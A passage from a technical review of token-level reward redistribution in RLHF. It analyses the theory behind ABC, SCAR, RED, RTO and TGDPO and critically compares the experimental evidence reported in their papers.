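Those mistakes matter most for tokens far from the reward. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward 100 tokens later enters a token's advantage with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The rest of the information about the outcome has to come from the critic's predictions. Rewards closer to the token enter its advantage with more weight, so redistribution could speed up PPO even when the potential itself adds little information.

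How much shaping helps also depends on the learner's initial value estimates. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping with a potential leads to the same updates as adding that potential to the initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this sensitivity on a 25-by-25 grid, using the ideal potential, which is each state's true value under the optimal policy. The optimal policy was the same in every case, but an agent whose estimates started at 0.01 learned the route quickly and reliably, while agents that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

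This matters for RED because many PPO implementations already initialise the critic from the reward model, so the critic's initial predictions are close to RED's potential. If RED then adds the same potential to the rewards, the correct prediction falls to $V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)$, and a nearly accurate critic becomes inaccurate until it adapts.

### Rewards that depend on later text

ABC gives token $t$ the reward $\alpha_t\, r(x,y)$, where $\alpha_t$ is the reward model's attention to that token and the weights sum to 1. To prove that this preserves the optimal policy, Chan and colleagues use the potential

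$$\Phi(s) = r(x,y)\sum_{k \text{ in } s}\alpha_k,$$

summed over the response tokens written so far. But $r(x,y)$ is the score of the finished response, and the attention weights come from it as well. The same opening can lead to a good response or a bad one, so it would need more than one potential.

Chan and colleagues note that the opening of a response determines the rest if the policy always picks the most likely token, and they suggest taking expectations when the policy samples. The policy samples in RLHF, but ABC uses the score of the response the policy wrote, not an expectation. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell therefore doesn't apply to ABC.

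The optimal policy is still unchanged, for the simpler reason that the rewards keep the same total. The total stayed the same in Chan and colleagues' experiments, which mixed the redistributed and original rewards using weights that sum to 1. Their proof instead adds the two rewards in full, which counts the score twice. With a KL penalty, this is equivalent to halving $\beta$, which changes the optimal policy.

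ABC loses the guarantee about the gradient. The following example, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows how much this can matter.

A policy answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with two words. The first is "Probably" or "Clearly" and has no effect on the score. The second is "Canberra", which scores 1, or "Sydney", which scores −1. At both positions, the policy currently picks each option with probability 0.5. Suppose a redistribution method assigns the entire score to the first word after the answer is finished.

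| Where the score goes | Reward-to-go for "Canberra" | Reward-to-go for "Sydney" | Average push towards "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the second word | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Half on each word | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| All on the first word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the expected gradient on the log-odds of "Canberra". All three versions keep the total reward and have the same best policy, which always answers "Canberra". But when the first word receives all the reward, none remains by the time the policy chooses the second, so the policy never learns the answer. The first word is credited with 1 or −1, but the choice between "Probably" and "Clearly" doesn't affect the score, so those updates average out to zero.

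A critic doesn't solve this. A perfect critic would predict zero future reward after the first word, so the second word's advantage would be zero for any $\lambda$.

The problem comes from ignoring earlier rewards. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* gives the usual justification, which is that earlier rewards are already fixed given the text so far and therefore contribute zero on average. Here the first word's reward depends on the second word, so leaving it out removes real information. In general, reward-to-go differs from the correct expected gradient by

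$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=2}^{T}\Big(\sum_{k<t} r_k\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The bias is zero if the text up to each token determines that token's reward, and usually nonzero otherwise. REINFORCE avoids the bias if it uses the whole response's total reward, but then how the redistribution divided the score makes no difference.

Redistributing reward in hindsight can even train the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose a two-word answer scores 3 if the second word is "Canberra" and 2 if it is "Sydney". For "Canberra", the redistribution gives 2.5 to the first word and 0.5 to the second. For "Sydney", it gives all 2 points to the second word. The totals are correct, but the second word's reward-to-go is 0.5 for "Canberra" and 2 for "Sydney", so training makes the worse answer more likely.

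The size of this bias in ABC depends on where the attention falls. At token $t$, the reward-to-go is the final score multiplied by the attention on that token and all later ones. If the attention is nearly all at the end, early tokens receive almost the full score and the bias is small. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern and criticised ABC for giving a large share of the reward to the final full stop while ignoring important words. The same pattern would keep ABC close to standard RLHF and limit the damage from hindsight.

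SCAR divides the score using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. It works as follows:

1. SCAR splits the response into tokens, phrases or sentences.
2. The reward model scores versions of the response in which some of these parts are blank.
3. A part's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, over every order in which the parts could arrive. SCAR approximates this average, since the number of combinations doubles with each extra part.
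4. Each part receives its Shapley value as a reward when the policy finishes writing it.

Shapley values sum to the full response's score, as long as an empty response counts as zero. They handle the Canberra example correctly, because adding "Probably" never changes the score, so its value is zero.

Shapley values work less well when parts depend on each other. Suppose a prompt asks for any capital followed by its country. "Vienna, Austria" scores 1, a mismatched pair scores −1, and an answer with either part blank scores 0. Each part's Shapley value is then half the score. By the time the policy writes the country, the capital is fixed, so only the country can make the pair right or wrong. But the country's reward-to-go is only 0.5 or −0.5, because the other half of the score is credited to the capital.

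Cao and colleagues also cite potential-based shaping in their proof that SCAR preserves the optimal policy, but they don't construct a potential. They show that each response's total reward is unchanged, which is enough for their theorem but doesn't establish whether the gradient is right.

### Where the literature discusses hindsight

Arjona-Medina and colleagues come close to the problem in RUDDER. They call a redistribution causal if the expected reward at each step depends only on what has happened up to then. Their appendix includes a warning that look-ahead advice, a shaping method whose reward depends on the next action, can't directly guide the choice of the current action. They also note that some methods of attributing a prediction to its inputs use later information. They prefer to use changes between successive predictions, but because the other methods have high variance, not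 because they lose credit.

Newer methods for reasoning models can reintroduce hindsight. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER by measuring how much each segment of reasoning raises the probability of a reference answer and solution. Each estimate uses only the text up to that point, but the method then normalises the shares of the reward across the whole response, so a segment's final share also depends on later segments.

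Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this most directly in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*. Their method compares the policy's predictions for each token with and without knowledge of what followed and whether the answer was correct. The more the predictions differ, the more of the response's advantage the token receives. They concede that these weights depend on the sampled response, so even subtracting a baseline can bias the gradient. They describe the method as optimising a "weighted surrogate" of the original objective.

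Their experiments suggest that such a bias can be tolerable. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method trained 1.2 to 2.3 times faster than GRPO, using one response per prompt instead of eight. Accuracy was similar overall, but better on mathematics and worse on coding and a household-task simulation. Each method had one training run. But Chen and colleagues multiply the response's advantage by a weight at each token instead of adding up rewards, so a token can't lose its credit to an earlier one, as "Canberra" did. None of these papers works out this loss of credit or measures its size in RLHF.

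### Why uniform spread isn't neutral

Researchers often compare a redistribution method with uniform spread, which divides the score equally among all tokens. Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both include this comparison. Chan and colleagues say that uniform spread adds no information, and equal shares indeed don't identify the important tokens, but they do change the updates.

Take a score of 6 and a response of four tokens, ignoring the critic and the KL penalty:

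| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the end, using reward-to-go | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Uniform spread, using reward-to-go | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Equal weights applied directly to the score | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Uniform spread gives each token a reward of 1.5, but the first token's reward-to-go includes all four rewards and the last token's includes only one. In a response of $T$ tokens, token $t$ gets a fraction $1 - (t-1)/T$ of its usual credit. The average is 62.5% for four tokens and just over half for a long response. So uniform spread gives early tokens more weight and reduces the overall step size. A perfect critic doesn't restore the missing credit, because its predictions shrink by the same fraction when response length is fixed.

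The KL penalty doesn't shrink with the score, so the effect is the same as doubling $\beta$ halfway through a 100-token response and multiplying it by 100 at the last token. Rescaling the advantages in each batch could restore the average step size, but not the balance between early and late tokens or between the score and the penalty.

The table's last row corresponds to *ARCA* (2026), which multiplies the response's advantage directly by token weights that sum to 1. With equal weights, every update is smaller by a factor of $T$. *ARCA* uses weights with the same sum for every method, so comparing them shows how they divide the credit and not just how large it is. It also notes that its uniform baseline is a length-normalised version of the usual update, so an experiment comparing that baseline with ordinary RLOO would change the scale too.

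When responses vary in length, spreading the reward uniformly over tokens also affects when the policy stops. Suppose an answer scores 6 whether it has four tokens or eight. If the policy stops at the fourth token, the reward-to-go there is 6/4, or 1.5. If it continues to eight tokens, each one earns 0.75 and five remain, including the fourth, so the reward-to-go at the fourth token is 3.75. The update favours the longer answer even though both have the same score. With a score of −6, both values become negative and the update favours stopping.

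A reward model's zero point is arbitrary. In standard RLHF, adding ten to every score leaves the expected update unchanged. When the reward is spread uniformly across tokens, the same addition could change a policy's bias from short answers to long ones.

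## Experiments that spread one score over a response

Uniform spread changes a policy's updates, but it is still a useful control for methods that try to find the important tokens. If such a method beats standard RLHF and uniform spread does almost as well, most of the improvement came from giving the reward earlier rather than from finding the right tokens.

Chan and colleagues ran this comparison for ABC, and Cao and colleagues ran it for SCAR. They disagree about whether spreading the score evenly over a response helps or hurts.

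### One review under five methods

Suppose a policy generates "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and the ending is moving." A reward model that scores positive reviews higher gives it a 2. The table shows the reward each part would receive, assuming the three parts are equally long. All the scores are invented.

| Method | "The plot is thin," | "but the acting is superb" | "and the ending is moving." |
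|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Uniform spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ABC | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| SCAR | −2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| RED | −2 | 3 | 1 |

ABC works as follows:

1. The reward model scores the finished response.
2. ABC takes the attention weights from the reward model's last layer, at the position that produces the score. It averages them over the layer's attention heads, which each compute their own set of weights.
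3. It discards the weights on the prompt and rescales the others to sum to 1.
4. Each token receives the score multiplied by its weight.

The example assumes that 10%, 30% and 60% of the attention falls on the three parts. ABC adds almost no computation, because the reward model calculates these weights anyway. But attention weights can't be negative, so if a response has a positive score, its bad parts also receive positive rewards, as the complaint about the plot does here. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

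SCAR needs to know how the reward model scores the review with some parts blank. Suppose the scores are:

| Parts present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Plot | −2 |
| Acting | 3 |
| Ending | 2 |
| Plot and acting | 1 |
| Plot and ending | 0 |
| Acting and ending | 4 |
| All three | 2 |

The three parts can be added in six different orders. The complaint about the plot lowers the score by 2 in every order, so its Shapley value is −2. The praise for the acting adds 3 if it comes before the praise for the ending but only 2 if it comes after, because the two compliments overlap, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. Likewise, the praise for the ending adds either 2 or 1, for an average of 1.5.

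With 24 tokens, this calculation would need about 16.8 million scores. Cao and colleagues reduce this number with Owen values, an approximation that arranges the parts into groups. When it calculates the value of one part, it includes or excludes each of the other groups as a whole. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of parts. They also reduce the number of parts by using phrases or sentences instead of tokens. A parser finds the phrases from the response's grammar.

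RED uses only the order in which the policy wrote the review. In the example, the score moves from 0 to −2, then to 1 and then to 2, so the rewards are −2, 3 and 1. These are the rewards for one of the six orders that SCAR averages over. RED needs much less compute than SCAR because one pass through the reward model can produce a score at every token.

SCAR and RED both rely on scores for incomplete text, but the reward model was trained to score complete responses. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (2026) raises this objection to SCAR, and Cao and colleagues list it among their method's limitations. RED's scores come from positions whose outputs preference training never used. *RED* describes a check in which 20 people each looked at ten responses with their token rewards. They judged 97% of the reward sequences reasonable. The check didn't include shuffled rewards for comparison, so it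 isn't clear how bad the rewards would have to be for people to reject them.

### How much of the gain uniform spread accounts for

Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both used PPO on the same three kinds of task:

- **Film reviews.** GPT-2 continued the opening of a review from the IMDb website, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive reviews.
- **Dialogue.** A 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered a user's request. A 3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on preferences for helpful answers, scored the result.
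- **Summaries.** The policy summarised Reddit posts, and a reward model trained on human comparisons scored the summaries. Chan and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, while Cao and colleagues used Pythia-1B.

Chan and colleagues ran the film-review experiment ten times. Cao and colleagues averaged their results over five seeds.

| Task | Experiment | Standard RLHF | Uniform spread | ABC or SCAR |
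|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Chan and colleagues | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | ABC: 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Film reviews | Cao and colleagues | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | SCAR: 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Dialogue | Chan and colleagues | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | ABC: 6.55 ± 0.04 |
| Dialogue | Cao and colleagues | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | SCAR: 7.31 ± 0.01 |
| Summaries | Chan and colleagues | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | ABC: 9.18 ± 0.17 |
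| Summaries | Cao and colleagues | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | SCAR: 4.35 ± 0.11 |

In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, ABC gained 0.77 over standard RLHF. Uniform spread gained 0.66, or about 86% as much, without using any information about which tokens mattered. The 0.11 difference between them is small but probably real, since their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. On summaries, the intervals for all three methods overlap, so there is no clear evidence that either kind of redistribution helped.

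The film review experiment is better evidence for ABC. Spreading the score evenly did worse than standard RLHF, while ABC did much better and reached standard RLHF's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. The average reward rose steadily as Chan and colleagues increased the share of the score they redistributed from none to all.

They also tried dividing the score using the policy's attention weights instead of the reward model's. This control keeps the shares uneven but takes them from a model that hasn't learned to judge sentiment. The resulting reward was about the same as with standard RLHF and slightly higher than with uniform spread. On this task, uneven shares alone were therefore not enough to match ABC, whose advantage probably came from something in the reward model's attention.

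### Why the effect of uniform spread reversed

On film reviews, spreading the score evenly over the response lowered the reward in Chan and colleagues' experiment but raised it in Cao and colleagues'. In dialogue, it raised the reward in Chan and colleagues' experiment and lowered it in Cao and colleagues'. These differences are surprising because Cao and colleagues reused Chan and colleagues' code for both tasks. For summaries, Cao and colleagues used different code because they had difficulty reproducing the earlier results.

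One possible reason is that Chan and colleagues report the average reward during training, while Cao and colleagues report the reward on test prompts after training. The first measure favours fast learning. A policy whose reward climbs steadily from 4 to 8 in the first quarter of training and then stays there averages 7.5. A policy that climbs steadily over the whole of training averages 6, though it also ends at 8.

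Training and test rewards can rank methods differently. In *RED*'s experiment with LLaMA-7B on a question-answering task, adding RED to RLOO lowered the reward on the training set from 1.26 to 0.30 but raised it on the test set from −0.08 to 0.25.

The difference in measurement could explain both reversals only if uniform spread affected the two tasks in opposite ways. In dialogue, it would have to make training faster at first but lead to a worse final policy. The worse final policy would make sense, because uniform spread shrinks the reward for later tokens without shrinking their KL penalty. On the film reviews, it would have to slow learning but lead to a better final policy.

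Response length explains even less. Chan and colleagues suggest that spreading the score uniformly helps more with long responses, which fits their own results. But Cao and colleagues found that it helped with film reviews of 16 to 24 tokens and hurt in dialogue, where responses could be up to 256 tokens long.

Training settings also differed, most obviously on film reviews, where Chan and colleagues used batches of 16 responses and Cao and colleagues used 128. Larger batches average out more noise, so redistribution should help less, yet uniform spread did better with the larger batches. In dialogue, both papers list the same reward model, batch size, learning rate and initial KL coefficient.

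In Cao and colleagues' film-review experiment, uniform spread beat standard RLHF by 0.87, about the same as the ±0.86 error on standard RLHF's score, so chance could account for some of the lead. Chance is harder to assess in their dialogue experiment, where they report errors of ±0.00. Separate training runs rarely agree that closely, so those errors may not reflect the variation between seeds.

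None of these explanations is convincing for both tasks. Still, the reversal means that the 86% figure may not hold elsewhere. In Cao and colleagues' dialogue experiment, uniform spread accounted for none of SCAR's gain, because it did worse than standard RLHF. Comparing SCAR only with uniform spread would have given SCAR a lead of 1.14, three times its lead of 0.38 over standard RLHF.

Hu and colleagues use a control that is easier to interpret. They give tokens more weight where the update is more closely aligned with what would raise the reward model's score, but they keep the average advantage across the response the same. With equal weights, the method would be ordinary GRPO, so GRPO serves as the uniform control. It also avoids the extra emphasis that spreading a score evenly puts on early tokens. Their method's lead over GRPO is therefore better evidence that identifying which tokens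 matter helps, although random uneven weights would also be a useful control.

### Longer responses made standard RLHF less reliable

Chan and colleagues tested the effect of length by forcing GPT-2's film reviews into four ranges: 20–30, 40–60, 90–110 and 140–160 tokens. Results for the shorter reviews resembled those of their main experiment. As the reviews got longer, standard RLHF became less stable, and the model often learned a good policy and then got worse as training continued.

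Every method that spread the reward, including uniform spread, remained stable. They also reached higher average rewards with long reviews than with short ones, perhaps because a longer review has more room for praise.

The average for standard RLHF fell mainly because more runs failed. The runs that succeeded generally did as well as the runs with shorter reviews. Spreading the reward therefore made training more reliable, even without identifying the important tokens. One likely reason is that PPO's advantage estimates give little weight to distant rewards, and spreading the reward uniformly gives every token some reward nearby.

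Better settings might also have prevented the failures. Chan and colleagues say they did not search extensively for settings that would make standard RLHF work with long reviews. They did show that the other methods still worked after the change in length, without retuning.

### RED's gains have no uniform control

RED's experiments cover newer models and more tasks. They use question answering from the Nectar dataset, Reddit summaries, and SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. These are the rewards on test prompts for the two models that also had an ABC comparison:

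| Task | Model | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | LLaMA-7B | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Question answering | Llama-3-8B | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| Summaries | LLaMA-7B | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Summaries | Llama-3-8B | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |

RED also improved Qwen2.5-7B, from 4.155 to 4.504 on question answering and from 0.623 to 1.668 on summaries. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, another version of the same paper, also reports that GPT-J improved from 3.816 to 4.555 on summaries. The improvements for LLaMA-7B were smaller with RLOO.

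ABC scored below ordinary PPO in all four rows. For Llama-3-8B on question answering, it finished slightly below the model's pre-RL score of 2.513. *RED* attributes this to attention weights that don't reflect the real credit. ABC's loss of credit to earlier tokens could also contribute. ABC's advantage in Chan and colleagues' experiments didn't carry over to this setting.

No run spread the score evenly over the response, so RED's improvement could come from its estimates of which tokens mattered or just from giving rewards earlier. One experiment tested how much the estimates mattered by adding random noise to each token's reward and subtracting the total noise at the end of the response. RED still beat standard PPO when the noise varied as much as the rewards.

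That is a mild test, however, because after the correction at the end, a token's reward-to-go changes only by the noise added to earlier tokens. That noise is independent of the policy's choice at the current token, so it makes updates noisier without biasing them. Shuffling the rewards among the tokens would have been a harder test.

Another comparison suggests that small details mattered a great deal. RED's total reward leaves out the reward model's score for the prompt, and one variant restored that score by spreading it evenly over the tokens. This doesn't change which policy is best, but LLaMA-7B's test reward on question answering fell from 3.475 to 2.772, a drop equal to about a third of RED's lead over PPO. Training-set rewards were almost identical, at 3.345 and 3.339.

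The drop might come from how spreading the score uniformly interacts with response length, or from ordinary variation between runs. It is hard to tell which, because RED's tables have no error bars.

The SafeRLHF results are also less consistent than the separate scores suggest. In one set of runs, the policy maximised half the difference between a helpfulness score and a harm score. The table applies that formula to the reported averages, leaving out the KL penalty:

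| Algorithm and model | Without RED | With RED |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, LLaMA-7B | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| PPO, Llama-3-8B | 7.66 | 7.50 |
| RLOO, LLaMA-7B | 0.24 | 0.11 |

RED raised the combined score in only one of the three cases. With RLOO, helpfulness rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but harm rose from 0.85 to 2.05. With PPO, when training adjusted the weight on harm automatically, RED raised helpfulness and lowered harm for both models.

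### Reward at the same KL divergence and the same cost

A policy can earn more reward by moving further from the reference model. To check for this, Chan and colleagues plotted average reward against KL divergence during training. ABC had a higher reward than standard RLHF at almost every value of KL divergence. Standard RLHF also moved too far from the reference model before coming back.

Cao and colleagues made a similar plot for film reviews and also found more reward for the same divergence. They took this as a sign that SCAR's improvements were genuine and didn't come from strange or meaningless text. The plot is good evidence that SCAR optimised the reward more efficiently, but the reward comes from the sentiment classifier. If the classifier overrated fluent but empty praise, a policy could exploit that without moving unusually far from the reference model.

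On question answering, RED's KL divergence rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. Models with higher rewards, including RED's, generally had higher KL divergence, so some of RED's lead might disappear if the methods were compared at equal KL divergence.

SCAR's extra scoring also takes compute, which its gains in reward have to justify. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours when SCAR divided the text into tokens and 7 when it used phrases. Cao and colleagues plotted reward against GPU hours, with one run per method. The token version fell behind ABC, while the phrase version reached a higher reward than any baseline in the same time. In another single-run comparison, the phrase version gained about as much reward per step as the token version, so there was little reason to use the slower one.

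### What LLM judges preferred

Chan and colleagues did not necessarily expect ABC to improve the final model much, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. They thought steadier training might still help PPO find a better policy. On AlpacaEval 2, an LLM judge preferred ABC's dialogue answers to standard RLHF's 69.3% of the time.

They suggest that the critic learned more accurately, since its training loss was much lower with ABC. But some of that drop is automatic, because giving rewards earlier leaves less for the critic to predict at later tokens, which shrinks its errors. If the score is spread evenly over a long response, a critic with the same percentage error at every token would have only about a third as much squared error as when the whole score comes at the end.

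SCAR's lead was smaller in dialogue than in summarization. In dialogue, the judge preferred SCAR's answers to standard RLHF's 56.3% of the time and to ABC's 54.9%. In summarization, a different judge preferred SCAR's summaries to standard RLHF's 61.2% of the time and to ABC's 60.3%.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, these win rates from Cao and colleagues' experiments imply that ABC would beat standard RLHF only about 51% of the time on either task. Chan and colleagues found a much higher rate for dialogue, 69.3%.

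GPT-4 also compared RED's answers directly with those of ordinary PPO:

| Task | Model | RED preferred | Tie | PPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | LLaMA-7B | 33.0% | 47.5% | 19.5% |
| Question answering | Llama-3-8B | 41.0% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| Summaries | LLaMA-7B | 51.5% | 5.0% | 43.5% |
| Summaries | Llama-3-8B | 51.5% | 2.5% | 46.0% |

RED did better each time, but its lead on question answering was large when measured by reward and more modest when judged by GPT-4. Twenty people also chose the best of three answers to ten questions per task. On question answering, they chose RED's answer 42.0% of the time and PPO's 23.5%. On summaries, the figures were 46.5% and 36.5%.

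None of these judged comparisons included a policy trained with uniform spread. The 86% figure for dialogue refers to reward during training, so it is still unknown how close uniform spread would have come to ABC's 69.3% win rate.

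## Local rewards learned from whole-response preferences, and how fine they should be

ABC, SCAR and RED all divide up a score from an ordinary reward model. A reward model can instead learn to score the parts directly, using the same data as standard RLHF. People only chose between whole responses in that data, so the model has to learn to score parts that nobody judged individually.

### Fitting part scores to whole-response choices

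The usual approach gives every part a score, adds the scores up, and puts the total into the Bradley-Terry formula where the single score used to be:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t(y_1) - \sum_t r_t(y_2)\Big).$$

Zhong and colleagues define token rewards in this way. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) averages the part scores instead of summing them.

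Either way, the preferences don't determine how to divide a total. The two-word answers to the earlier Australia question open with "Probably" or "Clearly" and end with "Canberra" or "Sydney". Suppose people's choices depend only on the city, and imply that the right city is worth 2 points more than the wrong one. All three rows below fit those choices equally well.

| Part scores | "Probably" | then "Canberra" | then "Sydney" | "Clearly" | then "Canberra" | then "Sydney" |
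|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All credit on the city | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Large scores that cancel | 5 | −4 | −6 | −5 | 6 | 4 |
| Scores from an ideal DPO model | 0 | 0.57 | −1.43 | 0 | 0.57 | −1.43 |

In the middle row, "Canberra" scores −4 after "Probably", even though it is correct and people preferred it. So a reward model can predict preferences perfectly and still give individual words scores that no person would agree with.

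For sums, this freedom does only limited harm. Going from the first row to the second adds a number to the opening word's reward and subtracts it from the next word's. This is potential-based shaping, so the best policy and the average gradient stay the same, but the gradient gets noisier. Without a critic, the second row produces much larger updates, and a critic would have to learn to predict −5 after "Probably" and 5 after "Clearly" to shrink them.

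The model's design determines which of the possible answers it learns. If a word's score couldn't depend on earlier words, "Canberra" would need the same score after either opening, and the large scores in the middle row would be impossible. Real reward models score each word using all the text so far, so they don't have this restriction.

Averaging the parts' scores leaves a more harmful ambiguity. Adding 1 to every part's score raises every response's average by 1, so it changes no predicted preference. But PPO maximises the sum of the rewards, so the same change gives a response with ten parts 10 more points and a response with three parts only 3. The preference data therefore don't determine how much an extra part should earn. Averages and sums can also rank responses differently. Two parts that score 1 each have a higher average than six parts that score 0.5 each, but a lower total.

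### Token rewards from a DPO model

DPO offers a way to get token scores without designing a new reward model. If a policy $\pi^*$ is optimal for a token reward $r_t$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best expected reward from that point on, after subtracting the KL penalty. The right-hand side is the original reward plus potential-based shaping. The log-ratio on the left is therefore one of the many token rewards that fit the preferences, and it credits each token with how much it improved the prospects of the response. The table's last row shows the result for $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that picks each word with probability 0.5. Its totals are 0.43 lower than the others, which makes no difference to the preferences.

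Zhong and colleagues used such log-ratios in the experiment on reward timing described earlier. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), treats a DPO model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ as an approximation of $\pi^*$ and runs PPO with the reward

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} \beta_3\, r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

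The second term is the usual KL penalty, and $r(x,y)$ comes from a 1-billion-parameter reward model. Here $\beta_1 = 0.05$, $\beta_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta_3 = 1$.

On AlpacaEval 2, with the length adjustment, RTO scored 27.0, compared with 17.4 for the DPO model that supplied its rewards. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, came closest with 25.5. RTO's lead over SimPO was larger on Arena-Hard, at 20.3 to 14.5 with the style adjustment. In a smaller test on Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, GPT-4 preferred RTO's summary to PPO's in 67 of 100 cases and to DPO's in 61.

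The lead over DPO need not come from better credit assignment. Leaving out the small reward model's score, the best policy for this reward is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2},$$

and $\beta_1/\beta_2$ is 5. If DPO made a response twice as likely, RTO's ideal policy would make it 32 times as likely, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. PPO may stop well short of that, but RTO still pushes further in the direction that DPO had already taken.

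An ablation gives better evidence about reward placement. Zhong and colleagues gave the DPO rewards token by token as before, but subtracted their total at the last token, so the response's total reward was just the small reward model's score. This version scored 27.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 19.2 on Arena-Hard, about the same as full RTO, so the total DPO reward contributed little. Giving the DPO rewards along the way is what helped. Because this is pure shaping, any benefit has to come from reducing noise or offsetting the critic's mistakes. A matching baseline would be PPO with the same small reward model and no DPO rewards, but the standard PPO run used a larger reward model.

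### Token weights inside DPO

DPO itself has no token rewards to move around, since it trains on the log-probability of whole responses. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, add weights to the sum over tokens. A response's score becomes

$$s(x,y) = \beta \sum_t w_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha \hat r_t & \text{in the chosen response} \\ 1 - \alpha \hat r_t & \text{in the rejected response,} \end{cases}$$

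where $\hat r_t$ is the log-ratio reward from an earlier DPO model. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary DPO. In a chosen response, tokens that the DPO model favoured get more weight. In a rejected response, the extra weight goes to tokens it disfavoured.

In Zhu and colleagues' formula, the weight of a disfavoured token in a chosen response falls below 1 but stays positive. The direct effect of training is therefore still to raise the token's probability, though less strongly than at a weight of 1, whereas Zhu and colleagues say that optimisation will lower it.

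Besides shifting emphasis, the weights can raise the probability of opening words that both responses share. In ordinary DPO, these words contribute equally to both scores and cancel out. With weights of 1.1 in the chosen response and 0.9 in the rejected one, they no longer cancel, and training makes them more likely because the earlier DPO training had already raised their probability. So TGDPO, like RTO, moves the policy further in DPO's direction.

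The theory behind the loss has a gap. In DPO, a term that depends only on the prompt is the same for both responses, so it cancels exactly. With token weights, the corresponding terms differ between the responses. Zhu and colleagues remove them anyway, arguing that the same policy maximises the preference probability with or without them. This is true for a single pair, but training adds up the loss over many pairs, and removing a different amount from each one changes how much each pair counts.

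The case for TGDPO therefore rests on its results. Zhu and colleagues had each model write five responses per prompt, and a reward model (PairRM or ArmoRM) picked the best and worst as the training pair. The table lists win rates for DPO first, then TGDPO. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn conversations.

| Model and labeller | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 → 43.9 | 30.4 → 34.3 | 37.5 → 41.9 |
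| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 42.5 | 36.2 → 40.5 | 46.3 → 45.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 → 35.8 | 23.2 → 25.4 | 29.4 → 36.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 43.0 | 26.4 → 30.7 | 43.1 → 46.9 |

The paper's headline gains of 6.2, 4.3 and 7.5 points are each the largest in their column. Most of the other gains are between 2 and 4 points, and one is negative.

It isn't clear that these gains came from finding the right tokens. For Llama-3-8B with PairRM, Zhu and colleagues took token rewards from two DPO models, one much weaker than the other (34.8 against 41.7 on AlpacaEval 2). The resulting TGDPO models scored 42.8 and 43.9 on that benchmark, and both scored 34.3 on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues interpret the similar scores as robustness, but the scores would also be similar if the exact token weights hardly mattered. Shuffling the weights among the tokens could test this.

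The size of the weights supports the same conclusion. The stronger of those two runs used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for the token rewards and an $\alpha$ of 0.5. The published formula would then give a token that the DPO model had made ten times as likely a weight of about 1.012 in a chosen response. Such small differences in weight seem unlikely to add four points on Arena-Hard. The extra pull towards the DPO model is equally small at each token, but it could add up over a long response.

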